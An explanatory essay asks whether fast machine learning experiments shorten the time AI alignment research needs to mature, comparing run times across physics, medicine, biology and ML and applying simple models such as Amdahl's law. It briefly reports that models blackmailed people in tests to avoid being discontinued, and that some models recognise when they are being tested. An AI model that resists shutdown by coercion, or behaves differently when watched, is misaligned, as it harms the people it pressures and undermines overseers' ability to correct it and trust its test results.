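# Does fast experimentation in machine learning shorten the time AI alignment needs to mature?

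## Why the length of an experiment matters to forecasts of alignment

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. The field is young. *How hard a problem is alignment?* (2026) dates it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, published 25 years earlier in 2001. Much of the progress it surveys came in the last five of those years, as researchers turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

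How much longer alignment research needs matters in practice because its deadline may be close. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) could arrive within two to three years. In an interview that Reed (2026) summarised for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Irving said the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he saw no compelling evidence that the plans will keep working once AI surpasses human level. The field might be ready by then if it needs three more years, but not if it needs thirty. Some researchers are less worried. *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an article in Transformer, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he believed current strategies would be enough.

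One way to forecast how long alignment will take to mature is to look at how long other sciences took, which gives estimates of decades. Critics of this method reply that researchers in the older sciences had to wait years for a single result, while many machine learning experiments finish in hours or days.

### What an alignment experiment consists of

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a piece of text into a continuation of it. Training adjusts the weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In post-training, they refine the model. They may train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (fine-tuning), or reward outputs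 they want and penalise those they don't (reinforcement learning). They typically alternate between these techniques and tests until they are satisfied with the test results.

Most alignment experiments are a small version of that alternation, in which researchers alter a model and then measure it, though some only measure an existing model. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gives an example in *Alignment is not solved*. In 2025, several companies' models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being discontinued. Leike's team wrote training data and prompts aimed at this fault and used them to train later models, and the rate of blackmail fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward. To measure alignment overall, the team has one model act as an auditor, which sets up a scenario and tries to draw the tested model into misbehaviour, and a separate model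 judge the transcript. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available.

An experiment cycle is one round of designing an experiment, running it, analysing the result and choosing the next one. Run time is the part of the cycle researchers spend waiting for the experiment to finish.

### What maturity would look like

A mature field has shared methods, accepted tests, and predictions that hold for cases nobody has tried yet. Without mastering the subject, an outsider can check whether newcomers learn much the same techniques wherever they train, whether good test results persuade rivals, and whether predictions come true. Successful prediction is the hardest of these signs to fake. A structural engineer can state what load a new bridge will bear before anyone drives across it. The equivalent in alignment would be a record of correct predictions, made before training begins,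 about how new models will behave in situations their developers never tested.

Alignment does not look like that yet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls AI evaluation an "emerging science and immature field". Researchers keep introducing benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do or tends to do), and developers keep improving their scores, gaming the tests and exhausting them. Scores overstate what AI agents can reliably do in real use. Some models now show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy.

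Solving alignment is different from the field reaching maturity. A laboratory could align a particular system with a method that nobody fully understands, and a mature field can still have famous unsolved problems. Some people forecast when somebody will "solve" alignment, while others forecast when the field will mature.

### The argument from past fields

A base rate, in this setting, is how long comparable past fields took, used as a starting estimate for a new one. The argument from base rates has a simple form:

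1. Past research fields took decades to mature.
2. Alignment is a young research field, and nothing known about it would make it mature much faster than they did.
3. So alignment will probably take decades, counted from its beginning.

The conclusion is a starting point, which better information about alignment itself can move. Numbers for the first premise are rough. One commenter in an online discussion of alignment held that major, intellectually demanding fields usually need at least 30 to 40 years before they settle into normal science, put the age of alignment at 10 to 15 years, and concluded that at least 25 to 35 remained. (The subtraction gives 15 to 30.)

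An informal count of ten fields found eight that had become established, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, and two that had not after 31 and 40. The median of the eight is 18 years. Including the other two raises it to 22.5, however long they take to become established. The people who made the count warned that the result probably depends heavily on which fields they picked. They also timed how long fields took to become established, not to mature, and a field can sustain itself well before it can predict anything.

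Forecasts made without such data are easy to criticize. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety. On a whiteboard, they drew their guesses for when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, would arrive. They then tried to do the same for when somebody would solve alignment, but very few of them had ever thought about that question. Those who gave a date ended up at 2037, fifteen years away.

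A write-up of the meeting turned the guess into a probability. It treated the date of a solution as a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years:

T(solution) ~ Normal(2037, 10)

The calculation randomly sampled pairs of dates, one from this distribution and one from a public forecast of when a weak form of AGI would arrive. The solution came first in about 59% of the pairs. One reader objected that the method treats the two dates as independent, which they very probably are not. A more basic weakness is that the 2037 figure came from the people in the room and the standard deviation was illustrative.

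Another reader proposed a better approach, which is to build a prior, or starting estimate, from research times across disciplines. One would find research programmes that were about as applied, conceptual, mathematical and well funded as alignment, and look up how long each took. Old grants from the National Science Foundation or DARPA, the American defence research agency, might supply the cases. The reader noted that a grant resembles a single sub-question of alignment more than the whole field, so one would also have to estimate how strongly progress on different grants is correlated. This matters because a field that needs twenty answers has to wait for the slowest, which can take much longer than the typical one if the twenty progress independently. The reader hoped the data would also show which conditions speed research up, such as how many teams work on the same project. Experiment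 length would be an obvious condition to include.

These forecasts count years, but effort can also be measured in person-years. *How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, spread over two centuries, and that work on alignment has taken roughly 3,600 to 27,000 so far. Both ranges are order-of-magnitude estimates that the author obtained largely by asking language models, and should carry little weight. Person-years also don't determine how many calendar years the work takes, because some of it is serial, meaning that the steps must follow one another and more people do not shorten them.

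### The objection from slow experiments

The objection is to the second premise. Experiments in alignment are known to take far less time than those in many of the older fields. A physicist who needs a new accelerator, or a physician who needs to know whether patients live longer, waits years to learn whether an idea was wrong. Those waits are part of the decades in the base rate. If a field matures through some number of rounds of trial and correction, and alignment completes each round in a fraction of the time, then alignment should need less time to mature than those fields did.

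*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) gives the objection some support. It tentatively suggests that high-energy physics has fallen into unproductive habits, despite its members' great mathematical ability, because new experimental evidence is extremely hard to get. Alignment, by contrast, constantly gets at least some evidence from machine learning. But the essay adds that the same habits are probably already taking hold in alignment, which implies that this evidence is not enough.

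The objection is weaker against forecasts that start from alignment's own record. A commenter on *How hard a problem is alignment?* argued that a person-year of research produces more now than in the nineteenth century, partly because alignment researchers can run and repeat experiments with few resources. The author agreed, but replied that the estimate of how much of the work is done (about 10%) is based on the last five years or so, when researchers already had those advantages. A forecast extrapolated from that period already includes the effect of fast experiments, so adjusting for them again would count them twice.

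### Where the time goes in one cycle

Whether a shorter run speeds up a field depends on the other stages of the research cycle. Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model agrees too readily with users who are wrong, and wants to train the habit out of it. In the design stage, the researcher writes a few hundred examples of polite correction, sets aside test questions that the model will not see in training, and decides what result would count against the idea. The run consists of fine-tuning the model and then giving the test questions to both the original and the altered version. A computer does this unattended, perhaps overnight. In the analysis stage, the score may show that the model now agrees with false claims less often, but the researcher has to read the answers to find out whether it has also begun to contradict users who are right. Finally, the researcher decides whether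 to write better examples, try a larger model, or drop the idea.

A trial of a blood-pressure drug has the same four parts in very different proportions. Physicians who want to know whether the drug prevents strokes first choose a comparison treatment and a number of patients, and obtain ethical approval. During the run they recruit patients, treat them, and wait to see who has a stroke. They then compare the groups and look for side effects. Finally, they decide whether to seek a licence, test another dose or give up. A richer sponsor can enrol more patients and so reach a firm count of strokes sooner, but it still can't learn in one year about a harm that takes five years to appear.

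In the trial, the run takes most of the time. In the fine-tuning study, the researcher may well spend longer on the examples and transcripts than the computer spends on training, and a faster computer would then save little. The split between researcher time and computer time also changes as the work becomes more realistic. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher reports that moving from toy models to real ones greatly lengthened each round of work because training took longer and the evaluations became less clear. Better hardware helps with the training time.

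### Two replies

Defenders of the longer forecast can grant that alignment experiments are fast and still hold that something else limits how fast the field matures. That limit may be conceptual progress, which means finding the right questions, quantities and explanations, as opposed to improving a score that everyone already accepts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction based on how people judge research. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a metric improved, and normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions follow from it. Conceptual research, in Carlsmith's sense, is work that people have to judge mainly by thinking about it, because they can't rely mainly on experiment or proof. Carlsmith counts a lot of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about that part.

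Conceptual progress in the wider sense happens inside normal science too. A team might spend months raising a model's score for honesty before somebody notices that the test was rewarding a cautious tone. Noticing this is conceptual progress, and it may come after three runs or three hundred. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* goes further, arguing that the quickest route to more powerful AI probably sheds little light on how the systems work, and that without a "science of artificial minds" the prospects for aligning AI smarter than people are quite dim. Surprising results also prompt new ideas, though, so faster runs might speed up conceptual progress as well. The history of other sciences offers some evidence on this question. If concepts set the pace, then a field whose experiments suddenly became much quicker should have kept getting its main ideas at about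 the old rate.

The other candidate is validation, which means showing that a result holds in the conditions that matter and not only in the test where it was found. Casper and Mindermann use the word in a slightly different engineering sense, separating validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification, which checks whether the system meets its specification. In either sense, a model can pass every test its developers wrote and still fail validation by doing something they never wanted. For alignment, the conditions that matter include systems more capable than any now available, which nobody can test. Cold Takes' *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* warned that reasons like this might make AI safety an unusually difficult science, in which people might be unable to tell whether they had reduced the risk.

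*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that even three hundred years of theory about aligning artificial superintelligence (ASI) would very likely end in a wrong consensus if nobody could test the theory a few times on a radically smarter AI. But it says humanity would probably solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. This is a large concession to people who stress fast experiments, because fast experiments provide retries. The disagreement is over whether a retry on today's models counts as a retry at aligning ASI.

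Leike is far more hopeful but sees the same gap. Researchers can still read and understand what current models produce. Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that once they cannot, the work will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Leike proposes building a model about as good as people at alignment research, while people can still check its work, and letting it take on the harder problem.

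The value of a quick test therefore depends on how well it predicts the slow outcome. A drug can lower blood pressure within weeks, and physicians who know that lower pressure means fewer strokes have by then learned most of what they wanted to know. If the link is weak, they still have to wait to see how many patients have strokes. The researcher with the over-agreeable model knows by morning how it does on the test questions, but it takes longer to find out how the model will behave with real users, or how a much more capable successor trained the same way will behave.

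## How long experiments take in machine learning, biology, medicine and physics

A figure for how long an experiment takes may cover only the run, the whole project, or the years spent building the apparatus. Comparisons between fields are misleading when they use a different kind of figure for each field.

Physicists took 48 years to find the Higgs boson. Theorists proposed the particle in 1964, and two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery in July 2012. Building the machine that found it, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), took almost 14 years, from approval by CERN's governing council in December 1994 to the first beam in September 2008. High-energy collisions began in March 2010, and the teams had their discovery a little over two years later. They needed that long because the LHC makes a Higgs boson in only roughly one of every few billion collisions.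 Much of the rest of the 48 years went on searches at earlier colliders, which failed to find it partly because the theory did not predict how heavy the particle would be.

A physicist may therefore wait months or a few years for an answer the LHC can provide, but decades for one that needs a bigger machine. If its member states fund the project, CERN plans to start building its next collider, the Future Circular Collider, in the early 2030s and to produce the first collisions in the mid-to-late 2040s.

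Medical trials need little apparatus, and most of the time goes into running them. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, a phase 1 trial, which mainly tests safety, usually takes several months. Phase 2, which looks for side effects and signs that the drug works, takes several months to two years, and phase 3, the large comparison that decides approval, takes one to four years. A commonly quoted figure for the whole path from laboratory to approval is 10 to 15 years. These are round numbers, not medians, and sponsors can shorten the schedule, as they did for the Covid-19 vaccines.

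A trial can take longer than the usual range. The American SPRINT trial, which compared two blood-pressure targets in 9,361 people, enrolled its first participant in November 2010 and took more than two years to finish recruiting. It had run for nearly five years when the organisers ended the comparison early, in August 2015, because people with the lower target were having fewer heart problems and deaths.

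### Laboratory biology

Cell and animal experiments are much quicker. Stephen Malina is a machine learning engineer at Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, Malina (2025) estimates that a simple experiment, such as giving *E. coli* bacteria the gene for a fluorescent protein, takes a few days and costs less than $100. Work on therapies takes longer. Malina thinks it is nearly impossible to finish a full cycle with mice in under two to four weeks for less than $1,000. That estimate assumes a limited budget, so a laboratory with more money might be faster.

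Malina estimates that biological processes themselves take hours to days, so they account for only part of the weeks an experiment can take. Labour and logistics take up much of the rest. A contract laboratory can take days just to quote a price, and testing a new protein takes weeks of tedious bench work. Some suppliers have cut these delays. Plasmidsaurus, for example, sequences a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) overnight for $15.

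Finding out why a biology experiment failed is also slow. If a cell culture doesn't grow, the cause may be a badly prepared medium, an ingredient added at the wrong time, or a temperature difference inside the incubator. Each check takes days and may rule out only one cause. A software engineer can start testing explanations for a failure within minutes. Malina attributes much of the gap in pace between computational and biological science to the faster feedback and greater control over variables in computational work.

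Malina's essay calls for faster biology but also describes a limit on what speed can achieve. Robots can now run, with little supervision, directed evolution, which improves a protein through repeated rounds of mutation and selection. But the method works only where researchers have defined what may vary and can measure progress towards the goal. Malina also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that people develop sound intuitions when feedback is fast and clear, and unsound ones when it is slow and noisy. The worry about alignment tests is that their feedback may be fast but misleading, a case between these two.

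### Machine learning runs, small and large

Experiment times vary more in machine learning than in the other fields covered here. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has collected training times for notable models since 2010. Among the earliest models, one image network took about four hours to train, several others took between one and four days, and a language model took three weeks. Small models can now train much faster, and some researchers have had AI agents work on five-minute training runs.

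At the other end of the range, pre-training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, can take months. Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, took up to 90 days. Developers seldom publish such figures now. In *gw's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) remarked in November that outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months. Some of that time is lost to breakdowns. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT, on 128 linked machines, hardware failures interrupted training at least every day or two.

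A computing cluster is also experimental apparatus, but a company can build one quickly by the standards of particle physics. In 2024 the AI company xAI reported that it had set up the first 100,000 chips of its Colossus cluster in an existing factory building in 122 days.

| Experiment | Run time | Whole project | Building the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a notable model, 2010–11 | 4 hours to 3 weeks | – | – |
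| Pre-training a frontier model, 2026 | usually 3–4 months (outside estimates) | – | 122 days for one very large cluster |
| Simple experiment in *E. coli* | hours to days | a few days | standard equipment |
| Therapy experiment in mice | – | 2–4 weeks or more, on a budget of $1,000 | standard equipment |
| Phase 3 drug trial | 1–4 years | 10–15 years, laboratory to approval | – |
| SPRINT blood-pressure trial | nearly 5 years | – | – |
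| Discovery of the Higgs boson | just over 2 years | 48 years, proposal to discovery | almost 14 years |
| Future Circular Collider (planned) | – | – | early 2030s to mid-to-late 2040s |

A dash marks a missing figure. The whole-project column has the most gaps in machine learning, where researchers record how long a computer ran far more often than how long the project took.

### Why frontier runs grew longer, and why they may stop

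Frontier training runs have become longer, though small runs may have become quicker. Epoch AI examined 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. It found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), which means it doubled about every two years. Across notable models of all kinds since 2010, training time grew by a factor of 1.2 a year. Alignment questions that require training a new frontier model from scratch have therefore been taking longer to answer.

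There is an economic argument that this can't go on. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a developer with a fixed budget who must finish a model by a deadline T and has to choose a starting date S. Starting later means better chips for the same money, but less time to use them. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially at a rate g, the total computation per dollar by the deadline is

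F = H₀ · e^(gS) · (T − S)

where H₀ is the computing power that a dollar bought at the outset. Differentiating with respect to S and setting the result to zero gives the best length for the run:

T − S = 1/g

A training run that goes on too long would lose to a rival that started later on better chips. If only chips improve, at a rate of 0.281 a year, the best length is about 3.6 years. Training methods improve too, and a developer more or less commits to a method at the start. Adding a rate of 0.541 for better methods shortens the best length to 1.2 years, and adding growth in budgets shortens it to 6.5 months. A May 2026 update to the article added a case in which the developer keeps buying new chips during the run but can't change the method, which makes the best length 10.2 months.

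Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with newer estimates, in which methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35. These factors convert to continuous rates of 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40. The ceiling on training time is therefore 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If training time kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, it would reach this ceiling around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

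The model describes developers' behavior poorly. In an informal check against 95 past runs, developers had used chips that were about two and a half years old on average, which is odd if they were timing their runs to get the newest hardware. Longer runs also tended to get more computation per dollar, so most developers could apparently have gained by training for longer. The longest run lasted six months, which contradicted only the tightest version of the model's limit on training time. One of the model's proponents has since said that, as far as he understands, developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the downside of releasing late. He still expects a limit of about a year to hold.

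### What late-2026 data add

If the length of frontier runs grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and reaches 8.6 months in May 2027, it should be about seven and a half months in December 2026. gw reports three to four months, about half that. If that is right, frontier runs stopped getting longer well before they reached the ceiling. But gw was only remarking in passing on other people's estimates, and the companies that know the true lengths haven't published them.

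Newer figures bear less directly on the ceiling on run length. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, measured after pre-training. Lower values mean better predictions. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. These figures don't show how long any run took. If better training methods are responsible, however, the argument for short runs becomes stronger, because a developer who commits to a method today misses more improvement during the run. If methods improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch's range, the formula gives a best run length of under six months.

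gw offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, and then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power at once. On that account the jump is mostly catching up, and gives little reason to lower the ceiling.

The computation used to train frontier models is still growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). Longer training runs used to supply part of that growth. If they no longer do, developers have to get all of it from more or faster chips. Alignment researchers would then not have to wait longer for each run, but each run would keep getting more expensive.

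### Where researchers' time goes

All these figures measure computer time. There is much less evidence on how machine learning researchers spend their time, and it comes from interviews, not time sheets.

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, spoke to eight researchers in companies, nonprofits and universities. Their descriptions suggested that forming hypotheses and planning take up relatively little of a project's time, though most stressed their importance. All eight said that coding and debugging can take a great deal of time, and this work remained a core part of the job even as they became more senior. Owen also asked what it would mean if an AI system could carry out a well-defined experiment by replacing one component of a model with a variant, fine-tuning the result and evaluating it. Their estimates varied enormously. One researcher said this would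 automate 60% of their time, while another said it would save hours or days in a project of several months.

Interviews from March 2024 suggest, by contrast, that running experiments holds researchers up more than coding does. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports what five current or former employees of leading AI companies said about an imaginary company in which 30 digital copies replace each employee, every copy thinks 30 times as fast, and the supply of chips grows only at its usual rate. Most named the run time of experiments as the main remaining constraint. One said it was already a constraint, because jobs were waiting in a queue for computing power. They guessed that 900 times the mental labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster.

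The two sets of answers are consistent when the size of the experiment is taken into account. Researchers told Forethought that coding time usually limits small experiments. Large experiments depend on computing hardware, and bugs delay them less because researchers have usually fixed the bugs in smaller trials. Faster computers would therefore do little to speed up small experiments, which are the ones people mean when they call machine learning fast.

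This evidence is limited. Thirteen people is a small sample, and the Forethought interviews concerned work on making AI more capable. Alignment researchers may well spend more time reading transcripts and deciding what a result means. The interviews are also old for this field. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites two sources in which researchers estimate that AI has made them more productive, by a factor of about two in one and four in the other. Both sources warn that these claims should be treated with a great deal of caution. If agents now do much of the coding, researchers spend a larger share of the day waiting and analysing results, even if neither takes longer than before.

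### What researchers can see and change

Speed is only one reason a neural network is easier to study than a living thing. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, works on interpretability (finding out how neural networks work inside). His essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives the other reasons his job is so much easier than a neuroscientist's.

Most of the advantages of studying a neural network rather than a brain concern access. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of neurons, while Olah can record every neuron in a network as it responds to millions of images. The recordings have no noise, the neurons don't tire, and if the first recording was the wrong one, the same neurons can be recorded unchanged the next day. Small recordings are also essentially instant, which is the only one of these advantages that is plainly about speed. Researchers can also read the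 strength of every connection, whereas a neuroscientist who mapped all the connections in a brain would still not know how strong each one was, or whether it was excitatory or inhibitory.

Researchers can also intervene in a network by switching off a chosen neuron, setting it to any value, or rewriting individual connections. In one study that Olah describes, switching off certain neurons in an image-generating network removed the trees or the windows from its pictures. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers can start from random noise and adjust the image until it excites the neuron as strongly as possible. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron responds to the whole head, but if only an eye emerges, it probably responds to eyes.

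Being able to study exact copies of the same thing may matter most for how a field matures. Two neuroscientists who study the same species still study different brains, and each brain is lost when the animal dies. Olah's colleagues all know that one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 detects cars, and anyone with a copy of the network can check. They built up thousands of shared reference points like this. A field can accumulate knowledge this way even if its experiments are slow.

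Some of these advantages have shrunk since 2021. The part of InceptionV1 that handles early vision has about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough to study one at a time, while the corresponding area of the human brain has about 150 million. A large language model, however, has millions of neurons. If a company keeps a model's weights private, only the company can record from the model's neurons and edit them. Researchers can copy a trained network perfectly, but if they train it again from a different random start, they get different neurons.

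Full access to a network doesn't guarantee understanding either. The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that the tools interpretability researchers share with neuroscience can still mislead. An intervention may wrongly suggest that a group of neurons performs some function, and a simplified picture of a network may match its behaviour on the training data but fail on new data. In the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a network's circuits completely grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Silencing every possible subset of just 100 neurons would take about 10³⁰ experiments, or some 40 trillion years at a billion a second. Faster experiments can't make such an exhaustive search practical, so researchers need ideas about which experiments to skip.

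### Which comparisons are fair

A small training run is a quick way to find out whether an idea deserves more attention, so it is best compared with a cell culture or a simple experiment in bacteria. The training run takes minutes or hours, while the biology experiment takes days. Machine learning's lead is smaller over the whole cycle than in run time, because people have to write the code and interpret the result, just as biologists have to prepare the culture. A five-minute run is also about 420,000 times shorter than a four-year drug trial, but that ratio is nearly useless because the two serve different purposes.

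A frontier training run is closer to a phase 3 trial. Both are expensive and rare, and both follow a long series of smaller tests that may have been misleading. One researcher told Forethought that some techniques work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for instance, may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2 although it works on GPT-4. A frontier run takes three to four months and a phase 3 trial takes one to four years, so the run is between 3 and 16 times faster. This slightly overstates machine learning's advantage, because a trial measures what happened to the patients, while a training run produces a model that nobody has yet observed in use.

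Much alignment research uses a large model that somebody else has already trained, so it needs neither a toy model nor a new frontier training run. For this work, pre-training is like the construction of the LHC, because it takes a long time but researchers can then run thousands of short experiments on the result. Those experiments are enough as long as the question is about that model. A researcher who wants to know whether a finding carries over to the next generation has to wait for a new model, which currently takes months, while particle physicists wait decades for a new collider.

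## What simple models say about faster experiments

A short formula shows how much time a field saves when its runs get shorter. Suppose the field matures after N cycles, each of which has to wait for the result of the one before. In each cycle, researchers spend a time d on design, r on the run, and a on analysis, which here includes choosing the next experiment. After the last cycle they spend a further time V on validating the final result. The total time is

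T = N(d + r + a) + V

N includes only cycles that depend on one another. If ten laboratories test ten drugs side by side, the field has completed one cycle.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Researchers need ten cycles, and in each they spend six months designing an experiment, three years running it and six months analysing it. A cycle therefore lasts four years and the ten cycles take 40, leaving validation aside for now.

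Someone then cuts the run to two days. A cycle now lasts just over a year, so the field matures in about ten years, a quarter of the time it took before. Further cuts achieve almost nothing, since even shortening the run from two days to two minutes would save only 20 days over the decade.

This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967. Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the time. If the part takes up a share p of the total and becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

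S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, p is 36/48, or 0.75, and s is about 550. The formula gives a speedup of just under 4, and an infinitely fast run would give exactly 4. The speedup is small when the faster steps take up only a small share of the project. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman considers a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

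Someone who forecasts alignment from an older field's base rate needs to know what share of that field's time went to waiting for experiments. If the field took 40 years, then with experiments as quick as those in machine learning it would have taken about ten years if waiting took up three quarters of the time, but 30 years if it took up a quarter. Interviews with machine learning researchers can't establish this share, because it depends on how physicists or physicians spent their time. A base rate taken from pure mathematics needs hardly any correction, because mathematicians seldom wait for an experiment.

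Validation reduces the speedup. If it takes five years regardless of how long the runs are, the slow field needs 45 years and the fast one needs 15, so the speedup falls from a factor of 4 to a factor of 3. With 20 years of validation, the speedup would fall to a factor of 2.

The example also assumes that researchers learn as much from a two-day experiment as from a three-year one. If they learn a quarter as much, they need 40 cycles of about a year each, which eliminates the entire gain from faster experiments.

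| Illustrative case | Cycles | Length of a cycle | Final validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year runs | 10 | 4 years | – | 40 years |
| Two-day runs | 10 | about 1 year | – | about 10 years |
| Two-day runs that teach a quarter as much | 40 | about 1 year | – | about 40 years |
| Three-year runs, with validation | 10 | 4 years | 5 years | 45 years |
| Two-day runs, with validation | 10 | about 1 year | 5 years | about 15 years |

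More generally, switching to quick experiments speeds up progress only if each one provides more than a certain fraction of the information a slow one did. That fraction is the new cycle length divided by the old. Quick experiments can therefore be very uninformative and still help a field where researchers spent nearly all their time waiting for results, but not one where they spent little time waiting, because its cycles hardly get shorter. How much researchers learn from a quick experiment depends on its predictive validity, meaning how closely its results track the outcome they care about.

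### Researchers adapt to faster experiments

The formula treats N, d and a as fixed, but people work differently when experiments become faster. *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such change with a model adapted from studies of how animals forage. In the model, a researcher spends a fixed time on discovery, which includes designing and running experiments, and then learns how valuable the project could be. The researcher then either drops the project or develops it further, for instance with follow-up experiments. Further development keeps adding value, but more and more slowly.

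It makes sense to stop developing a project once another week on it would yield less than an average week of research. For a project worth v, this happens at the time t where

v · u′(t) = λ

Here u(t) is the share of the project's value that the researcher has obtained by time t, u′(t) is the rate at which that share grows, and λ is the value the researcher produces per unit of time over many projects. If discovery gets shorter, the researcher gets through more projects and λ rises. The researcher then stops work on each project earlier, drops more of their projects, and develops the rest less thoroughly. If tools speed up development instead, the researcher makes each project more thorough.

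This is a reason to expect N to rise when r falls, since a field learns less from each thinly developed project. The field need not lose overall, because a shorter discovery phase always raises λ in this model, so the researcher produces more value per year despite the thinner projects. But Duede and colleagues deliberately leave out any increase in errors, which may be the main harm when a field checks its results less carefully.

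The same change in habits could also save time, because a researcher who risks losing only two days of computing may not spend six months preparing for it. If design in the worked example fell to one month, ten cycles would take just under six years. The total speedup would then be well above a factor of 4, which is the limit under Amdahl's law when only the runs get shorter.

### When thinking also gets faster

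AI systems might shorten design and analysis much further. In the imaginary company that Forethought asked researchers about, each digital employee thinks 30 times as fast as a person. At that speed, the 12 months of design and analysis in each cycle of the worked example would take about 12 days. Ten cycles would still take about 30 years with three-year runs, but less than five months with two-day runs. Short runs therefore matter far more to a field whose researchers think very fast. With two-day runs, five years of validation would make up more than nine tenths of the total time.

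Amdahl's law limits progress only while some necessary part of the work stays slow. It has come up in a dispute over AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research by very large factors. *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* grants that AI systems with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could partly make up for slow coding and slow runs, but holds that the slowest step can still limit the whole process. In the cycle formula, a smaller N would offset a large r. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* concedes that an earlier critique misinterpreted what the scenario meant by a superhuman AI researcher, though the critic still finds the largest speed-ups hard to accept.

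If people keep directing the research, their work may be that slow part. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) divides a task into E small decisions. An AI agent can handle the routine ones, but a person has to explain the right outcome for each novel one. People also check the agent's output and correct its mistakes. Human effort H therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task, and better agents reduce only the effort per decision.

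Good automatic tests can reduce it a great deal. In one of Liang's calculations, the human effort per decision is

H/E = ν(1 − 0.8q) + 0.05(1 − q) + 0.02

where ν is the share of novel decisions and q runs from 0, when only a person can check the output, to 1, when a machine can check all of it. If 80% of the decisions are novel, effort per decision falls from 0.87 without automatic checking to 0.18 with complete checking, nearly a fivefold drop. The size of the drop depends on the figure of 0.8, a rate of self-correction that Liang stipulates. It also depends on having a test that people can trust. Liang places frontier research among the tasks that are both novel and hard to check automatically, which need the most human effort. A fast experiment moves a research question out of that group only if its result can stand in for a person's judgement.

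Liang also says the assumption most likely to fail is that the agent learns nothing lasting during a task. If the agent did learn, it might meet fewer and fewer novel decisions, and human effort could then grow much more slowly than the task.

### Soares's model of serial research

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a toy model that doesn't include experiments. It assumes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year chunks and done in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. In his more realistic version, this part takes 1,800 people ten years because only 10% of them do the job correctly, and only half the time. The remaining 100 person-years form four chunks that each take at least 25 years, however many people help.

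With enough people to work on everything at once, the research takes 25 years, and doubling the workforce would not shorten that. Soares used the model to criticise alignment work that also makes AI more capable. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it completes all 900 person-years of parallel work, because only 24 years remain for the chunks that take 25.

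If faster experiments shrink every parallel chunk from five years to a month, the research still takes 25 years. If they shorten the serial chunks by only a fifth, it takes 20. In this model, fast experiments save time only by shortening the serial chunks, and how much they save depends on how much of the 25 years people spend waiting for results.

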